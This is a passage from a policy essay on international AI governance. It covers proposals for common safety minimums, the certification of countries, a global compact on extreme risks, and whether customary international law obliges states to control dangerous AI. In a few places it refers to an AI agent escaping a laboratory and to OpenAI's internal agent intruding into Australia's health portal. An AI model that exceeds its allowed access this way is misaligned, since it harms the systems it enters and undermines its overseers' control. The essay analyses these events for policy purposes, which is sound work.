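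The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* welcomed Amodei's support for binding rules but objected to the international half of his plan. It argued that if the risks are as large as he believes, governance cannot stop at the coalition's border. This objection is sound by the test of laxity, because a rule on biological weapons that left out China would leave out the second-largest producer of frontier AI. His September proposal for agreements that every country can support is a better fit.

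His company also has a stake in the rules. Roytburg pointed out that the kind of safety regime Anthropic and OpenAI want would be easiest for a few well-funded companies to meet. That is a good reason to examine details such as how large a model must be before testing is required and who pays for the tests, but it does not show that the tests are unnecessary.

### Certifying countries

A common minimum also needs a way to pressure countries that ignore it. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. Each country would write and enforce its own rules for civilian AI, and the organisation would check whether they met minimum standards. Participating countries could then refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries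 what they need to build AI.

Trager and colleagues modelled this on existing arrangements in aviation, shipping and finance. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, assesses whether other countries' aviation authorities meet international standards. Mexico failed this assessment in May 2021, and its airlines could not add flights to the United States until it passed again in September 2023. Mexico kept its own aviation authority, but the restriction gave it a strong reason to improve that authority.

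This pressure works best on countries that would lose more than their trading partners if they were shut out of the market. If the organisation refused to certify the United States, Kenya would have to ignore the decision or give up American software, which would hurt Kenyan hospitals before it hurt any company in California. A similar system in finance has already caused resentment. Pakistan spent four years on the Financial Action Task Force's list of countries under increased monitoring for money laundering and terrorist financing, although it was not a member of the task force.

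Some of the necessary institutions and rules already exist. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national policies, gives countries credit if their accreditation bodies have joined arrangements for recognising one another's certificates, and if their compliance reviews or market-access rules cover AI services from abroad. But these certificates cover many kinds of products, and a laboratory that can certify household appliances may not be able to tell whether an AI model is hiding its abilities.

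*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a specialised International AI Agency, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear sites, to set standards, check compliance and help spread the benefits of AI. The argument is that governments will want assurance that others are not undercutting them. This assurance matters most for governments that would gladly be strict if they could be sure their rivals were too.

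### The Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks

*The Essential Convergence* (2026), from the Mumbai think tank Strategic Foresight Group, is the year's most detailed proposal. It calls for a compact that would cover only the most severe risks and leave other AI regulation alone. According to ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence Between the United States, China* (2026), the compact would set minimum safeguards against two "ultimate dangers", AI that enables weapons of mass destruction and AI that causes an irreversible loss of human control. It would create no central regulator. ICT4Peace reported after the July launch that the think tank's reasoning was the same as the test of laxity, because it argued that a single regulatory failure in one country could affect the whole international system.

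Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) describes the compact's five parts. Governments would define unacceptable uses in an accord, and a separate protocol would give them common standards for identifying and managing frontier risks. They would share reports of incidents, including near misses. An international insurance facility would cover risky systems only if their developers met strict safety standards. For the most dangerous scientific models, a "two-key" rule would require both the developer and an independent body to approve a release.

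Strategic Foresight Group argues that countries that buy AI instead of building it can use certification, insurance or government purchasing to set safety conditions for any system that operates in their markets. Brazil and South Africa have large markets, and the United Arab Emirates has money to invest in data centres. If such countries acted together, they could make careless developers lose a lot of business.

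Importing countries have the least direct control over the two dangers that the compact puts first, because refusing to buy a foreign chatbot does not protect them from an epidemic or from an agent that escapes from a foreign laboratory. No purchasing rule would have kept OpenAI's internal agent out of Australia's health portal. Purchasing rules also do little to keep out published weights. Importing countries would have to use indirect pressure, for instance by refusing all of a company's products until it let outsiders inspect its research.

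The think tank also named four extreme risks, and one of them, mass manipulation, fits poorly in a common minimum. Influence campaigns can cross borders and may do great damage to a democracy, but governments disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. If the minimum covered manipulation, a government could demand that foreign companies silence its critics in the name of safety. A narrower rule, such as a ban on secretly running fake accounts in another country's elections, might avoid this, though states that run such accounts would be reluctant to sign.

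The think tank's president, Sundeep Waslekar, said that countries could agree to treat a model as high-risk if its training used more than 10^26 to 10^27 operations, ICT4Peace reported. The EU's AI Act already sets a threshold of 10^25, which is ten to a hundred times lower. Any such threshold will become outdated as developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing.

Supporters say agreement is already forming. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* cites frontier risk frameworks in China and the United Arab Emirates, laws in Brazil and South Korea, and guidance in the EU and India. GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, co-hosted the compact's launch, so it is not neutral. These documents show that governments have similar worries, but they are weaker evidence that governments would accept the same limits, because guidance is not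 binding and the frameworks may set different standards.

### Does safety slow development?

Poorer countries would have little reason to accept a common minimum if it made them poorer. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argued in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* that it need not have this effect. They think safety and security make lasting development possible, because people adopt technology they trust and investors prefer predictable rules.

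One of their examples is the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost more than $2 billion and never produced electricity. They blame a failure to deal with local risks, and contrast this with the International Atomic Energy Agency's practice of building safety into its help for countries that want nuclear technology. Another example is M-PESA, the Kenyan service that lets people send money by mobile phone. They credit its institutional backing and strong security with winning the public's trust, which helped it spread and transform the economy.

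They also describe the cost of neglecting security. A ransomware attack in 2022 hit more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies and cost about 2.4% of the country's GDP. Their figure for Africa is less reliable. They put the cost of cybercrime in 2021 at $4.12 billion, or 10% of African GDP, but Africa's GDP that year was well over $2 trillion, so $4.12 billion would be less than 0.2% of it.

*AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries (Extended Abstract)* (Wiaterek and Perlo, 2025) presents the case studies as evidence that countries do not have to choose between safety and development, but the cases do not establish this. The Philippine government abandoned the Bataan nuclear plant in 1986, after the fall of Ferdinand Marcos, amid allegations of corruption and soon after the Chernobyl disaster. Someone who distrusts regulation could even cite Bataan as evidence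 against the paper's claim, arguing that safety fears kept a finished power station closed.

The mobile money service M-PESA is also ambiguous evidence. Kenya's central bank let it start in 2007 before there was a full set of rules on mobile payments, but required safeguards for customers' money. Nigeria was stricter about who could run such services and for years kept phone companies from leading them, and mobile money spread much more slowly there. The comparison suggests that a few well-chosen protections helped mobile money spread, while broader restrictions slowed it. This gives some support to a common minimum, but not to safety rules in general.

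Nuclear power and mobile money were chosen because they fit the argument, so they cannot show how often safety helps. To learn that, researchers would need to include safe technologies that failed and carelessly developed ones that made countries rich. The two cases also provide little evidence about rules for frontier AI, which would mostly bind companies in other countries.

A common minimum would probably hurt a country with no frontier developers mainly by making it wait longer for new models. Suppose that AI adds half a percentage point a year to Kenya's growth, and that safety testing makes each new model arrive three months late. Kenya's output would then be about an eighth of a percent lower than without the delay, or roughly $150 million a year in an economy of $120 billion. The delay would take about 19 years to cost Kenya as large a share of a year's output as the ransomware attack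 cost Costa Rica, or about two years if AI added five points a year to growth.

Testing might also cause no delay if developers did it while preparing a model for release. But the calculation leaves out people who could have used the model in those three months, some of whom might have needed it urgently.

### The defenders whom the safeguards blocked

Hugging Face had an urgent need of this kind after the July 2026 break-in, when safeguards stopped its staff from using closed models to investigate. The investigation required submitting many real attack commands from a log of the agents' actions, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

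They turned to Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, and ran it on their own computers. It helped them reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days. Running it locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company's systems.

The disclosure did not identify the models that refused or their origin. Fortune's *hugging face turns to chinese open source ai to fend off autonomous* (2026) mentioned one unnamed model from a leading American company. Delangue also called the models that refused American in his later speech to the Security Council.

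David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, concluded from the episode that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle", according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Hugging Face was more careful, saying the episode was "not an argument against safety measures" on commercial models and advising defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

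The episode is good evidence that safeguards can harm the people they are supposed to protect. It is weaker evidence against a common minimum, because the companies had chosen these safeguards without any government requiring them. A shared rule could require fuller access for verified defenders, even a hospital in Togo, if it also specified who would verify them and how quickly.

If a common rule had required the same safeguards on Chinese open models, Hugging Face might have had nothing to fall back on. Differences between national rules can limit the damage when one set of rules turns out to be wrong. But an attacker can use whichever model has the weakest safeguards, so the differences that helped Hugging Face could also help the next intruder. This trade-off is a strong reason to keep the common minimum narrow, with strict limits on help with biological weapons and more flexible ones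 on cybersecurity.

### How far publics differ

Countries may also want different rules because their people feel differently about AI. In Ipsos's *AI Monitor 2024*, which covered 32 countries, 83% of respondents in China said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos surveyed people online, and its samples in poorer countries tend to be more urban and educated than the population, so some of the gap may come from differences in who was sampled.

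Pew Research Center found a similar spread across 25 countries in *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). About half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited about AI, but only 16% of South Koreans were. Given both surveys, a single set of rules on everyday AI seems unlikely to please everyone.

People can be enthusiastic about AI in general and still want safety rules. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey of people in 47 countries, *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 70% thought AI needed regulation, and about three quarters expected international laws to play a part.

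Pew also asked whom people trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55% trusted their own government, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. These figures are a reason to prefer arrangements like the one Trager and colleagues proposed, in which national authorities enforce the shared rules. A minimum written by the two main developer states would probably start out with little public support elsewhere.

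Research on moral judgements suggests that people in different cultures might agree on the basics. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) asked volunteers around the world whom a driverless car should save in an unavoidable crash. People almost everywhere preferred to save more lives. The preference for saving the young over the old varied more and was weaker in many East Asian countries. This pattern fits the case for a common minimum, but the volunteers were self-selected internet users, and a crash is much simpler than a decision about AI.

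Governments have become more interested in AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of 194 statements at the General Assembly's debate in September 2026 mentioned it, compared with five statements four years earlier. It is much less clear what citizens would give up for safety, because the big surveys mostly cover general hopes and fears, and seldom particular rules.

### What evidence would settle the dispute

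If some countries required safety tests before others did, researchers could measure fairly directly how much later each new model arrived in those countries and whether local businesses grew more slowly than similar ones elsewhere. They would have to separate the effect of these tests from other causes of delay, such as privacy law. A delay of a few weeks with no visible effect on growth would undermine Pakistan's worry, while a delay of a year would largely confirm it.

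Researchers should study the Hugging Face problem with an experiment. They could give security teams in several countries the same records of a simulated attack and randomly assign each team a model with ordinary safeguards, a model with special access for defenders, or an open model. They could then compare how long each team took to find the damage, and how much the same models helped people playing the attacker. Defenders would lose little under a common rule if special access worked as well as an open model for a hospital in Togo, but poorer countries would have good reason to refuse such a rule if special access worked only for large American firms.

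A government could also test whether a common safety rule leaves it free to shape a model's values. It could train a model on its own languages and values, then check whether the model still refused to help with biological weapons and whether meeting that requirement had changed its answers about religion, family or politics. Survey researchers could ask people in many countries whether they would accept a three-month wait for new models in return for such tests, and vary the length of the wait to see when their answers changed.

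The benefit of a common minimum is much harder to measure than the burden it imposes, because nobody can count the epidemics that a rule prevented. Researchers can test how much a model helps novices with harmless laboratory work that requires skills similar to those needed for a biological attack, and whether safeguards remove that help. These tests would show whether the rules make an attack harder, but not how many people want to attempt one.

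## Whether international law already requires states to act

States already owe one another some duties under customary international law, which consists of rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it. These rules bind states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Foster, in *Stringent due diligence under customary international law*, gives the example of the United States, which remains bound by customary rules on climate change after it leaves the Paris Agreement. Governments could take years to agree on a common minimum for AI, and any of them could refuse to sign it. If custom already requires a developer state to control dangerous AI, other states have a legal complaint when it fails to do so, even without such an agreement.

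### The no-harm rule

In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, drifted into Washington State and damaged farms and forests. A private company owned the smelter, but the United States took its complaint to Canada. In 1941 arbitrators ruled that a state may not use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the injury is serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. The Trail Smelter award became the classic source of the no-harm rule, the duty of a state to prevent activities under its control from causing significant harm in other states.

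Another source is a 1949 judgment of the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. The Court still held Albania responsible, because Albania watched the strait so closely that it must have known about the mines, and it had not warned the ships. The Court said every state has an obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts contrary to other states' rights.

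Both cases are useful for AI, where private companies build most frontier models, because Canada did not run the smelter and Albania may not have laid the mines. Coco and Dias (2024) argue in *Handle with Care* that both principles already apply to AI. They read Corfu Channel as requiring a state to act against harmful conduct that it knows, or should know, is coming from its territory, even when private groups are responsible.

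Governments disagree about how far this duty extends to digital harm. Finland, France and the Netherlands have accepted that it applies in cyberspace. Israel in 2020 and Britain in 2021 said that states had not yet behaved consistently enough to make it law there. The same disagreement applies to an AI agent that breaks into foreign computers.

### The 2001 articles and "physical consequences"

The International Law Commission, a group of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, tried to spell out the no-harm rule in its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. Under the articles, a state must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm abroad, or at least to minimise the risk. It must require operators to get permission before starting a hazardous activity, base that permission on an assessment of the risk, and notify any state the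 activity might affect. In an emergency, it must warn those states without delay. The articles never became a treaty, but international courts cite them as evidence of customary international law.

The articles define the activities they cover to include both those with a high probability of significant harm and those with "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". This definition suits catastrophic AI risk well, since a government can't escape the articles just by arguing that an AI catastrophe is unlikely.

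The articles also apply only to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The Commission chose this limit to keep the project manageable, and mainly wanted to exclude economic policy, such as a change in interest rates that ruins exporters abroad. The articles would not cover Filipino call-centre workers who lost their jobs to American AI.

Pandemics and power cuts count as physical harm, but the Commission's commentary also requires the harm to arise from the nature of the activity itself. In its example of a weapons stockpile, the articles cover the danger of an accidental explosion, because the stored materials are explosive, but not the danger that somebody uses the weapons in a war.

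By this reasoning, loss of control is easier to fit under the articles than misuse. An agent that escapes from a laboratory and shuts down a foreign hospital resembles the exploding stockpile, although one could object that software has no physical quality. A terrorist who uses a published model to make a virus is more like the army that takes weapons from the store. That comparison is imperfect, because a government that lets a company publish a model allows anyone to obtain it, which goes further than storing weapons.

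The limit applies to the Commission's text and not necessarily to the customary rule. The Corfu Channel judgment has no such limit, so a state harmed by misuse could rely on it instead. That state would then have to show that the developer state knew, or should have known, that the misuse was coming.

That condition probably defeats any Australian claim against the United States over the health portal. An intrusion into government servers may well infringe Australia's sovereignty, but published accounts do not suggest that U.S. officials knew in June what OpenAI's agent was doing. The harm was also slight and hardly physical. Albanese's complaint about the twelve-week delay would be legally stronger if U.S. officials, and not only OpenAI, had known about the intrusion and kept quiet.

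### What due diligence demands

The no-harm rule requires due diligence, which means a state must make reasonable efforts to prevent harm but need not guarantee that none occurs. A state that tests models carefully may therefore have broken no rule even if one of them causes a disaster. But a state cannot excuse ignoring an obvious danger on the grounds that a private company built the model.

Samantha Besson, a professor of international law, describes due diligence as a middle way between holding a state responsible for everything its people do and holding it responsible only for what its officials do. *Due Diligence in International Law* (Besson, 2023) describes a standard with a fixed minimum, roughly what any reasonably governed state would do. Above that minimum, what a state must do depends on six factors, which the table applies to the United States.

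| Factor | A state must do more when | The United States and frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | it knew of the danger, or should have known | A 2023 White House research plan already mentioned existential risk from advanced AI |
| Capacity | it has the money, staff and technical means | Probably greater than any other state's |
| Control | the source is on its own territory | Most leading developers have their headquarters there |
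| Likelihood | the harm is more probable | Experts disagree widely |
| Severity | the harm would be worse | Mass death in the worst case |
| Vulnerability | the people at risk need more protection | High in countries with weak hospitals and old software |

The United States could argue for a low standard only on likelihood. China would also find it hard to argue for one on the other factors, since its companies are close behind American ones and its government supervises them closely. Malawi would face a much lower standard. It would still have to do what it reasonably could, such as acting on a warning that someone in Blantyre was using an open model to attack foreign banks, but it couldn't be expected to test frontier models.

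A government might try to limit its duty by not looking for dangers. Besson's knowledge factor partly prevents this, because it includes what a state should have known. The International Court of Justice went further in its climate opinion of July 2025, holding that states must actively seek the scientific information they need to judge a risk, although a state that lacks the resources to do so may not be at fault.

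### The argument from precaution and the right to life

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, make the fullest case that international law already requires states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They rely less on the no-harm rule than on the precautionary principle, which the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment made famous. According to the declaration, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

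1. Precaution is a general principle of international law, and it applies to threats to human health and life as well as to the environment.
2. AI may threaten human extinction, and scientists disagree about whether it does.
3. The human right to life obliges states to protect people from foreseeable threats, including those that private companies create.
4. Precaution extends that obligation to grave threats that remain uncertain.
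5. States must therefore regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

The argument is attractive because it does not require proof of the danger first. Druzin and colleagues draw a comparison with small island states in the 1991 climate negotiations, when the science was less settled. Vanuatu's ambassador told delegates that his country could not wait for conclusive evidence, because "the proof, we fear, will kill us."

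#### Is precaution binding law?

Support for the first step is mixed. Treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and the sea include precaution, and the European Union's courts apply it to public health. But Druzin and colleagues acknowledge authorities on the other side. In a 2006 dispute over genetically modified crops, a World Trade Organization panel observed that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general or customary principle. Some scholars accept it as custom only for the environment.

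The climate opinion moved the law slightly towards their position. The Court treated precaution as a principle that guides how states interpret and apply other rules, not as a separate duty that a state could breach. But it agreed with an earlier ruling of the law-of-the-sea tribunal that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks".

This weakens the first step, but there is an easier way to reach a similar conclusion. Lawyers can argue that a state already has a duty to prevent serious harm abroad, and that it breaches this duty when it ignores credible warnings, without having to show that precaution is an independent principle of law. The remaining weakness is that the Court was discussing environmental harm. An engineered virus might count, since the Court has described the environment as including "the very health of human beings",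 but no ruling has yet stretched the word that far.

Critics also object that precaution can forbid too much. Delaying medical AI carries risks too, so a principle that required governments to avoid every uncertain danger would also require them to avoid the delay. Druzin and colleagues reply that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the best-known source of this objection, makes an exception for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. They add that the Rio wording calls for cost-effective measures, meaning the cheapest way to reach a given level of safety, and not for proof that the benefits exceed the costs. Cost-effectiveness can help a government choose between two safety measures, but it can't settle how much safety to aim for, which is the subject of most of the dispute over AI.

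#### Does an uncertain threat engage the right to life?

The right to life is in every major human rights treaty, including the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. These treaties bind states, not companies, so OpenAI cannot itself violate the Covenant. But a state can violate the right to life by failing to control a private danger. In 1993, for example, methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people in the slum beside it. Experts had warned of such an explosion two years earlier, and in 2004 the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated the right to life.

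But Turkey knew of a specific danger to identifiable people. In cases about threats from criminals, the same court asked whether the authorities knew of a "real and immediate risk" to someone's life. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, uses the looser test of a "reasonably foreseeable" threat and accepts that a state can violate the right to life even if nobody dies.

Druzin and colleagues cite the Committee's 2022 decision in a case that Torres Strait islanders brought against Australia over rising seas, because it considered dangers 10 to 15 years away. The Committee found that Australia had violated the islanders' rights to family life and to their culture, but not their right to life, because it thought Australia still had time to protect them. The decision shows that a distant threat can fall within the right to life. It also suggests that the Committee wants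 strong evidence of government failure before it finds a breach, and forecasts about AI are much less certain than the science of sea-level rise.

A state has more trouble calling a threat unforeseeable once its own officials have described it. Governments now have the UN panel's warnings, the incidents of summer 2026 and, in some cases, their own test results. These are probably enough to make some AI dangers foreseeable, especially that AI will help people carry out cyberattacks. The risk of extinction is much more contested, so a claimant would do better to base a claim on a specific danger from a particular model.

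#### Does the right protect people abroad?

A duty to protect people in other countries is the hardest part of the argument to establish. Under the Covenant, a state must secure rights to everyone "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The Human Rights Committee reads this to include people abroad if a company's activities on the state's territory would directly and foreseeably affect their lives. In 2017, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights took a similar view of environmental damage.

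The European Court of Human Rights took the opposite view in April 2024. Six young Portuguese people had sued Portugal and 32 other countries over climate change. The court dismissed the claims against the other 32, holding that a state does not gain jurisdiction over people abroad by emitting greenhouse gases that harm them. A Kenyan endangered by a British AI model would face the same obstacle in suing the United Kingdom. In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice did not decide when a state exercises jurisdiction outside its territory.

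The Covenant is also hardest to apply to the two main developer states, the United States and China. The United States ratified it in 1992 but rejects the Committee's reading of it. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it. Druzin and colleagues can answer that the right to life is also part of customary law, which binds both countries. But they would then need to show that the customary right protects people abroad from private companies, which is no better established than the point they set out to prove.

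The right to life therefore most clearly protects people inside the developer state. It gives Americans a stronger claim to protection from American AI than it gives Nigerians, which is odd if both face the same danger. The no-harm rule is the stronger basis for protecting people abroad, because its whole purpose is to protect other countries.

#### What would satisfy the duty?

Courts leave states much of the choice about how to protect life, but for dangerous activities a state must, at a minimum, regulate licensing, operation, security and supervision. For frontier AI, this could mean requiring developers to tell the government about the largest training runs, testing models before release for whether they can help with biological weapons, inspecting security, and keeping a legal power to stop a release. Coco and Dias propose similar measures, including impact assessments and continued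 human oversight.

Druzin and colleagues would go further and put the burden of proof on developers, who could not market a product until they fully understood its potential harm. They admit that this version of precaution does not yet have enough international support. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a pulp mill. Nobody fully understands how today's models work, so the stronger rule would amount to a ban on new ones. The weaker rule, that a government must test for known dangers and act on what it finds, has much better legal support and would still prohibit inaction.

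### What the climate opinion adds

On 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice issued a unanimous advisory opinion on what states must do about climate change. The General Assembly had asked for it at the request of a group of countries led by Vanuatu. *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (Simmons & Simmons, 2025) describes the opinion as authoritative guidance but not binding. The opinion is useful for AI because the Court explained in unusual detail how the no-harm rule works when the danger is global and private companies cause most of it.

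Much of that explanation is general. The Court held that a state must have and enforce laws and procedures to control dangerous activities. The more probable and serious the harm, the more a state must do. According to ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private companies under its jurisdiction. The Court drew these duties from cases about mines, rivers and genocide as well as from climate law, so they should apply to any serious danger that the no-harm rule covers.

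The Court also said that non-binding standards can help show what diligence requires. This could matter for AI, where governments and companies have written many voluntary standards. If most leading developers test whether their models can help people make biological weapons, a government that lets another company skip the test will find it harder to defend its conduct as reasonable.

#### Stringent due diligence

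The Court applied a "stringent" standard to climate change because the risk was "indisputably established". It relied on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has assessed the science since 1988 and whose conclusions governments approve. The standard is harder to extend to AI, because the UN's AI panel is about a year old and has given no probability for a catastrophe.

Severity might make up for some of this uncertainty. The Court told states to consider the probability and seriousness of harm together, and the 2001 articles cover unlikely disasters. So a court could require a great deal of a developer state without calling the risk certain. But it could not simply copy the climate standard. A government whose experts sincerely doubt the danger would have a better defence than an oil-producing state has today.

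Climate law also gives judges a benchmark for states' conduct. States have agreed to try to limit warming to 1.5 degrees, and each must publish a national plan. Foster notes that a state that fully complies with the climate treaties probably meets most of its customary duties too. Nobody has agreed on an equivalent target for AI, so a judge would have to decide without one whether a month of testing was enough.

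#### Many small contributions

No single country causes climate change. The Court held that this does not excuse any state, because each must consider the cumulative effect of its own and others' actions, even if its own share is hard to identify.

The Court's reasoning on cumulative harm is unnecessary for an accident in one AI laboratory, because the source would be a single company in a single country, as at Trail. It matters more when many developers each take a small risk. Suppose ten companies in four countries each had a 1% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year. Each government could say that its own companies were fairly safe, but the chance of at least one accident would be almost 10%. On the Court's reasoning, each government should consider the combined risk.

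The analogy is limited because everybody's emissions add to the same warming, whereas one company's accident usually doesn't make another's worse. The companies do affect one another by racing, but treating competitive pressure as a kind of transboundary harm would be new for a court. The 2001 articles would count against it because they require physical consequences.

The Court also found a customary duty to cooperate. States must make good-faith efforts towards collective action, though they need not sign treaties. If this duty applied to AI, a government that refuses all international rules on AI would find its position hard to defend. The Court tied the duty to protecting the environment, but it also pointed to the UN Charter, which commits members to cooperate on a much wider range of problems.

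#### Duties to all states

Ordinarily, only a state harmed by a breach can complain about it. But a state owes an obligation erga omnes (Latin for "towards everyone") to the international community as a whole, so any state may demand compliance. Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* reports that the Court classed the duty to protect the climate system from significant transboundary harm as erga omnes. The Court reasoned that all states have a common interest in shared parts of the planet, such as the atmosphere and the high seas.

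AI models are not a shared part of the planet. But in a 1970 judgment the Court recognised such duties for a different reason, the importance of the rights involved, and named the bans on genocide and slavery as examples. A duty to prevent the deaths of millions could qualify on that ground. This argument is plausible, but no court has accepted it.

The label may matter less for AI than it first seems, because if a model could cause a worldwide catastrophe, every state is at risk and can complain on its own behalf. The label would matter more if the danger were regional. For example, if Chinese negligence threatened to cause an epidemic mainly in Laos, and Laos was afraid to protest because it depended on China, Brazil could protest instead.

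### A government that knows and does nothing

Suppose American government testers discover that a new model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, and that anyone can easily remove its safeguards. The company plans to publish the weights in a month. Officials could stop the release, as they showed when they forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, but they choose not to. Kenya learns about the tests from a leak.

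This is close to the strongest possible case. The government knows of the danger, has the means to prevent it and controls the territory where the company operates, and the harm could be enormous. It has plainly failed to exercise due diligence under Besson's factors. American lawyers would answer that the no-harm rule concerns pollution, that a criminal, not the model, would cause the epidemic, and that customary law contains no rule on AI. Kenya's argument would be stronger than the American one if judges followed Corfu Channel, but weaker if they kept to the 2001 articles.

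Kenya's difficulty before the release is that no harm has occurred, and international courts have rarely found a breach of the duty of prevention without harm. They more readily enforce procedural duties. In 2015 the International Court of Justice held that Costa Rica had broken the law by building a road along the Nicaraguan border without first assessing its effects, even though Nicaragua had not proved that the road did significant harm. Kenya's best complaint might therefore be that the United States had not assessed the risk to other countries or warned them.

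If an epidemic followed, Kenya would have to prove that the model caused it. This could be very hard, because the culprit might have acted in a third country and the company would have no record of what someone did with a downloaded copy. Loss of control might be easier to prove, because investigators can sometimes reconstruct an agent's actions from computer logs, as Hugging Face did.

#### Where Kenya could go

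The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its authority. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it, and China has none. Kenya could sue either country only if the two shared a treaty that covered the dispute and let the Court decide it. Gambia relied on such a treaty in 2019 to sue Myanmar under the Genocide Convention over the treatment of the Rohingya, although Gambia itself had suffered no harm.

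The 1972 convention against biological weapons obliges each member to prevent anyone on its territory from developing them. This duty might help if someone developing such weapons were in the United States. But a member that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto.

Kenya could also try the Human Rights Committee. The United States has agreed that other states may complain to the Committee about American violations of the Covenant, but states have practically never used this procedure, and the Committee cannot order a state to do anything. Individual Kenyans cannot complain there, because the United States has not accepted individual complaints. They also could not easily rely on the Covenant in an American court, because the Senate approved it on the understanding that it would not by itself create rights enforceable there.

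The result would differ for other developer states. Britain accepts the International Court's authority with exceptions. Peru could probably sue it over a model that a London laboratory built, but Kenya could not, because Britain excludes disputes with Commonwealth members. People living in Britain could go to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind the government. A victim's chance of a hearing therefore depends more on where the company is based than on how dangerous the model is.

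#### What Kenya could get

If Kenya did find a court, it could seek the usual remedies. The regional news agency PINA, in its report on the climate opinion, lists these as an end to the wrongful conduct, a guarantee that it will not recur, and full reparation to injured states. Before the release, Kenya would want an order to stop it. Afterwards an order would come too late, and the main remedy would be money. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) discusses pooled schemes for paying such compensation. A state that had suffered no harm could demand that the breach stop, but it could claim reparation only for the victims.

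For a purely procedural breach, Kenya might get only a declaration that the United States had acted unlawfully. The Court went no further than that against Costa Rica over its road, and Uruguay kept its pulp mill running after the Court found that it had failed to notify Argentina properly.

Without a court, an injured state may take countermeasures, which means suspending a duty it owes to the wrongdoer until the wrongdoer complies. The European Union could put serious pressure on the United States this way, for instance by suspending trade concessions. Kenya has the same legal right, but using it would probably hurt Kenyan exporters more than any AI company.

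Legal claims can change behaviour even when nobody can enforce them. In 1973, Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific. France refused to take part, but in 1974 it announced that it would move the tests underground, and the Court held that there was nothing left to decide. Protests and boycotts had also put pressure on France, which went on testing underground for two more decades.

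### Whether any custom specific to AI exists

No customary rule deals specifically with AI. A new custom forms only when states follow a general and consistent practice and believe the law requires it. So far neither condition is met. Only a few states host frontier developers, and they regulate them differently. Governments that test models or share warnings usually describe this as voluntary or as good policy. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, which sets out the views of the nonprofit Partnership on AI, says only that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow AI agents on their territory. It adds that an agent's unpredictable behaviour may make harm hard to foresee, and a state is usually responsible only for harm it could foresee.

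The requirement that states act from a belief in a legal duty is easy to overlook. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen-bomb test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died. The United States paid Japan $2 million but said it did so without regard to legal liability, so the payment is poor evidence that the law required it. If the United States and China set up their channel for AI incidents but call it a courtesy, the channel will do equally little to create a legal rule.

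American and Russian opposition also matters, because a state that objects clearly and consistently while a new customary rule is forming can avoid being bound by it. American officials have told the UN several times that they reject global control of AI, which may be enough to exempt the United States. But an objection cannot release a state from a rule already in force. The United States would find it especially hard to disown the no-harm rule, because it won the case that established it.

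The dispute is therefore mainly about whether the existing rule on cross-border harm covers AI, rather than whether AI has a rule of its own. An arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible for a smelter's pollution without needing a customary rule specific to smelters. The existing rule covers physical disasters from AI accidents fairly clearly and misuse less clearly. It covers digital intrusions only if Britain and Israel are wrong to doubt that it binds states in cyberspace.

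States could settle much of this by what they say after the next incident. Suppose an American AI agent damaged a Brazilian power station, Brazil protested that the United States had broken the no-harm rule, and the United States replied that it had taken reasonable care. Because it had not denied the duty, the United States would have come close to accepting that the rule applies. A few exchanges like that, especially if Chinese officials answered complaints in the same way, would be better evidence of customary law than speeches. Australia has so far expressed its disappointment mainly to OpenAI, and complaints to a company create no precedent between states.

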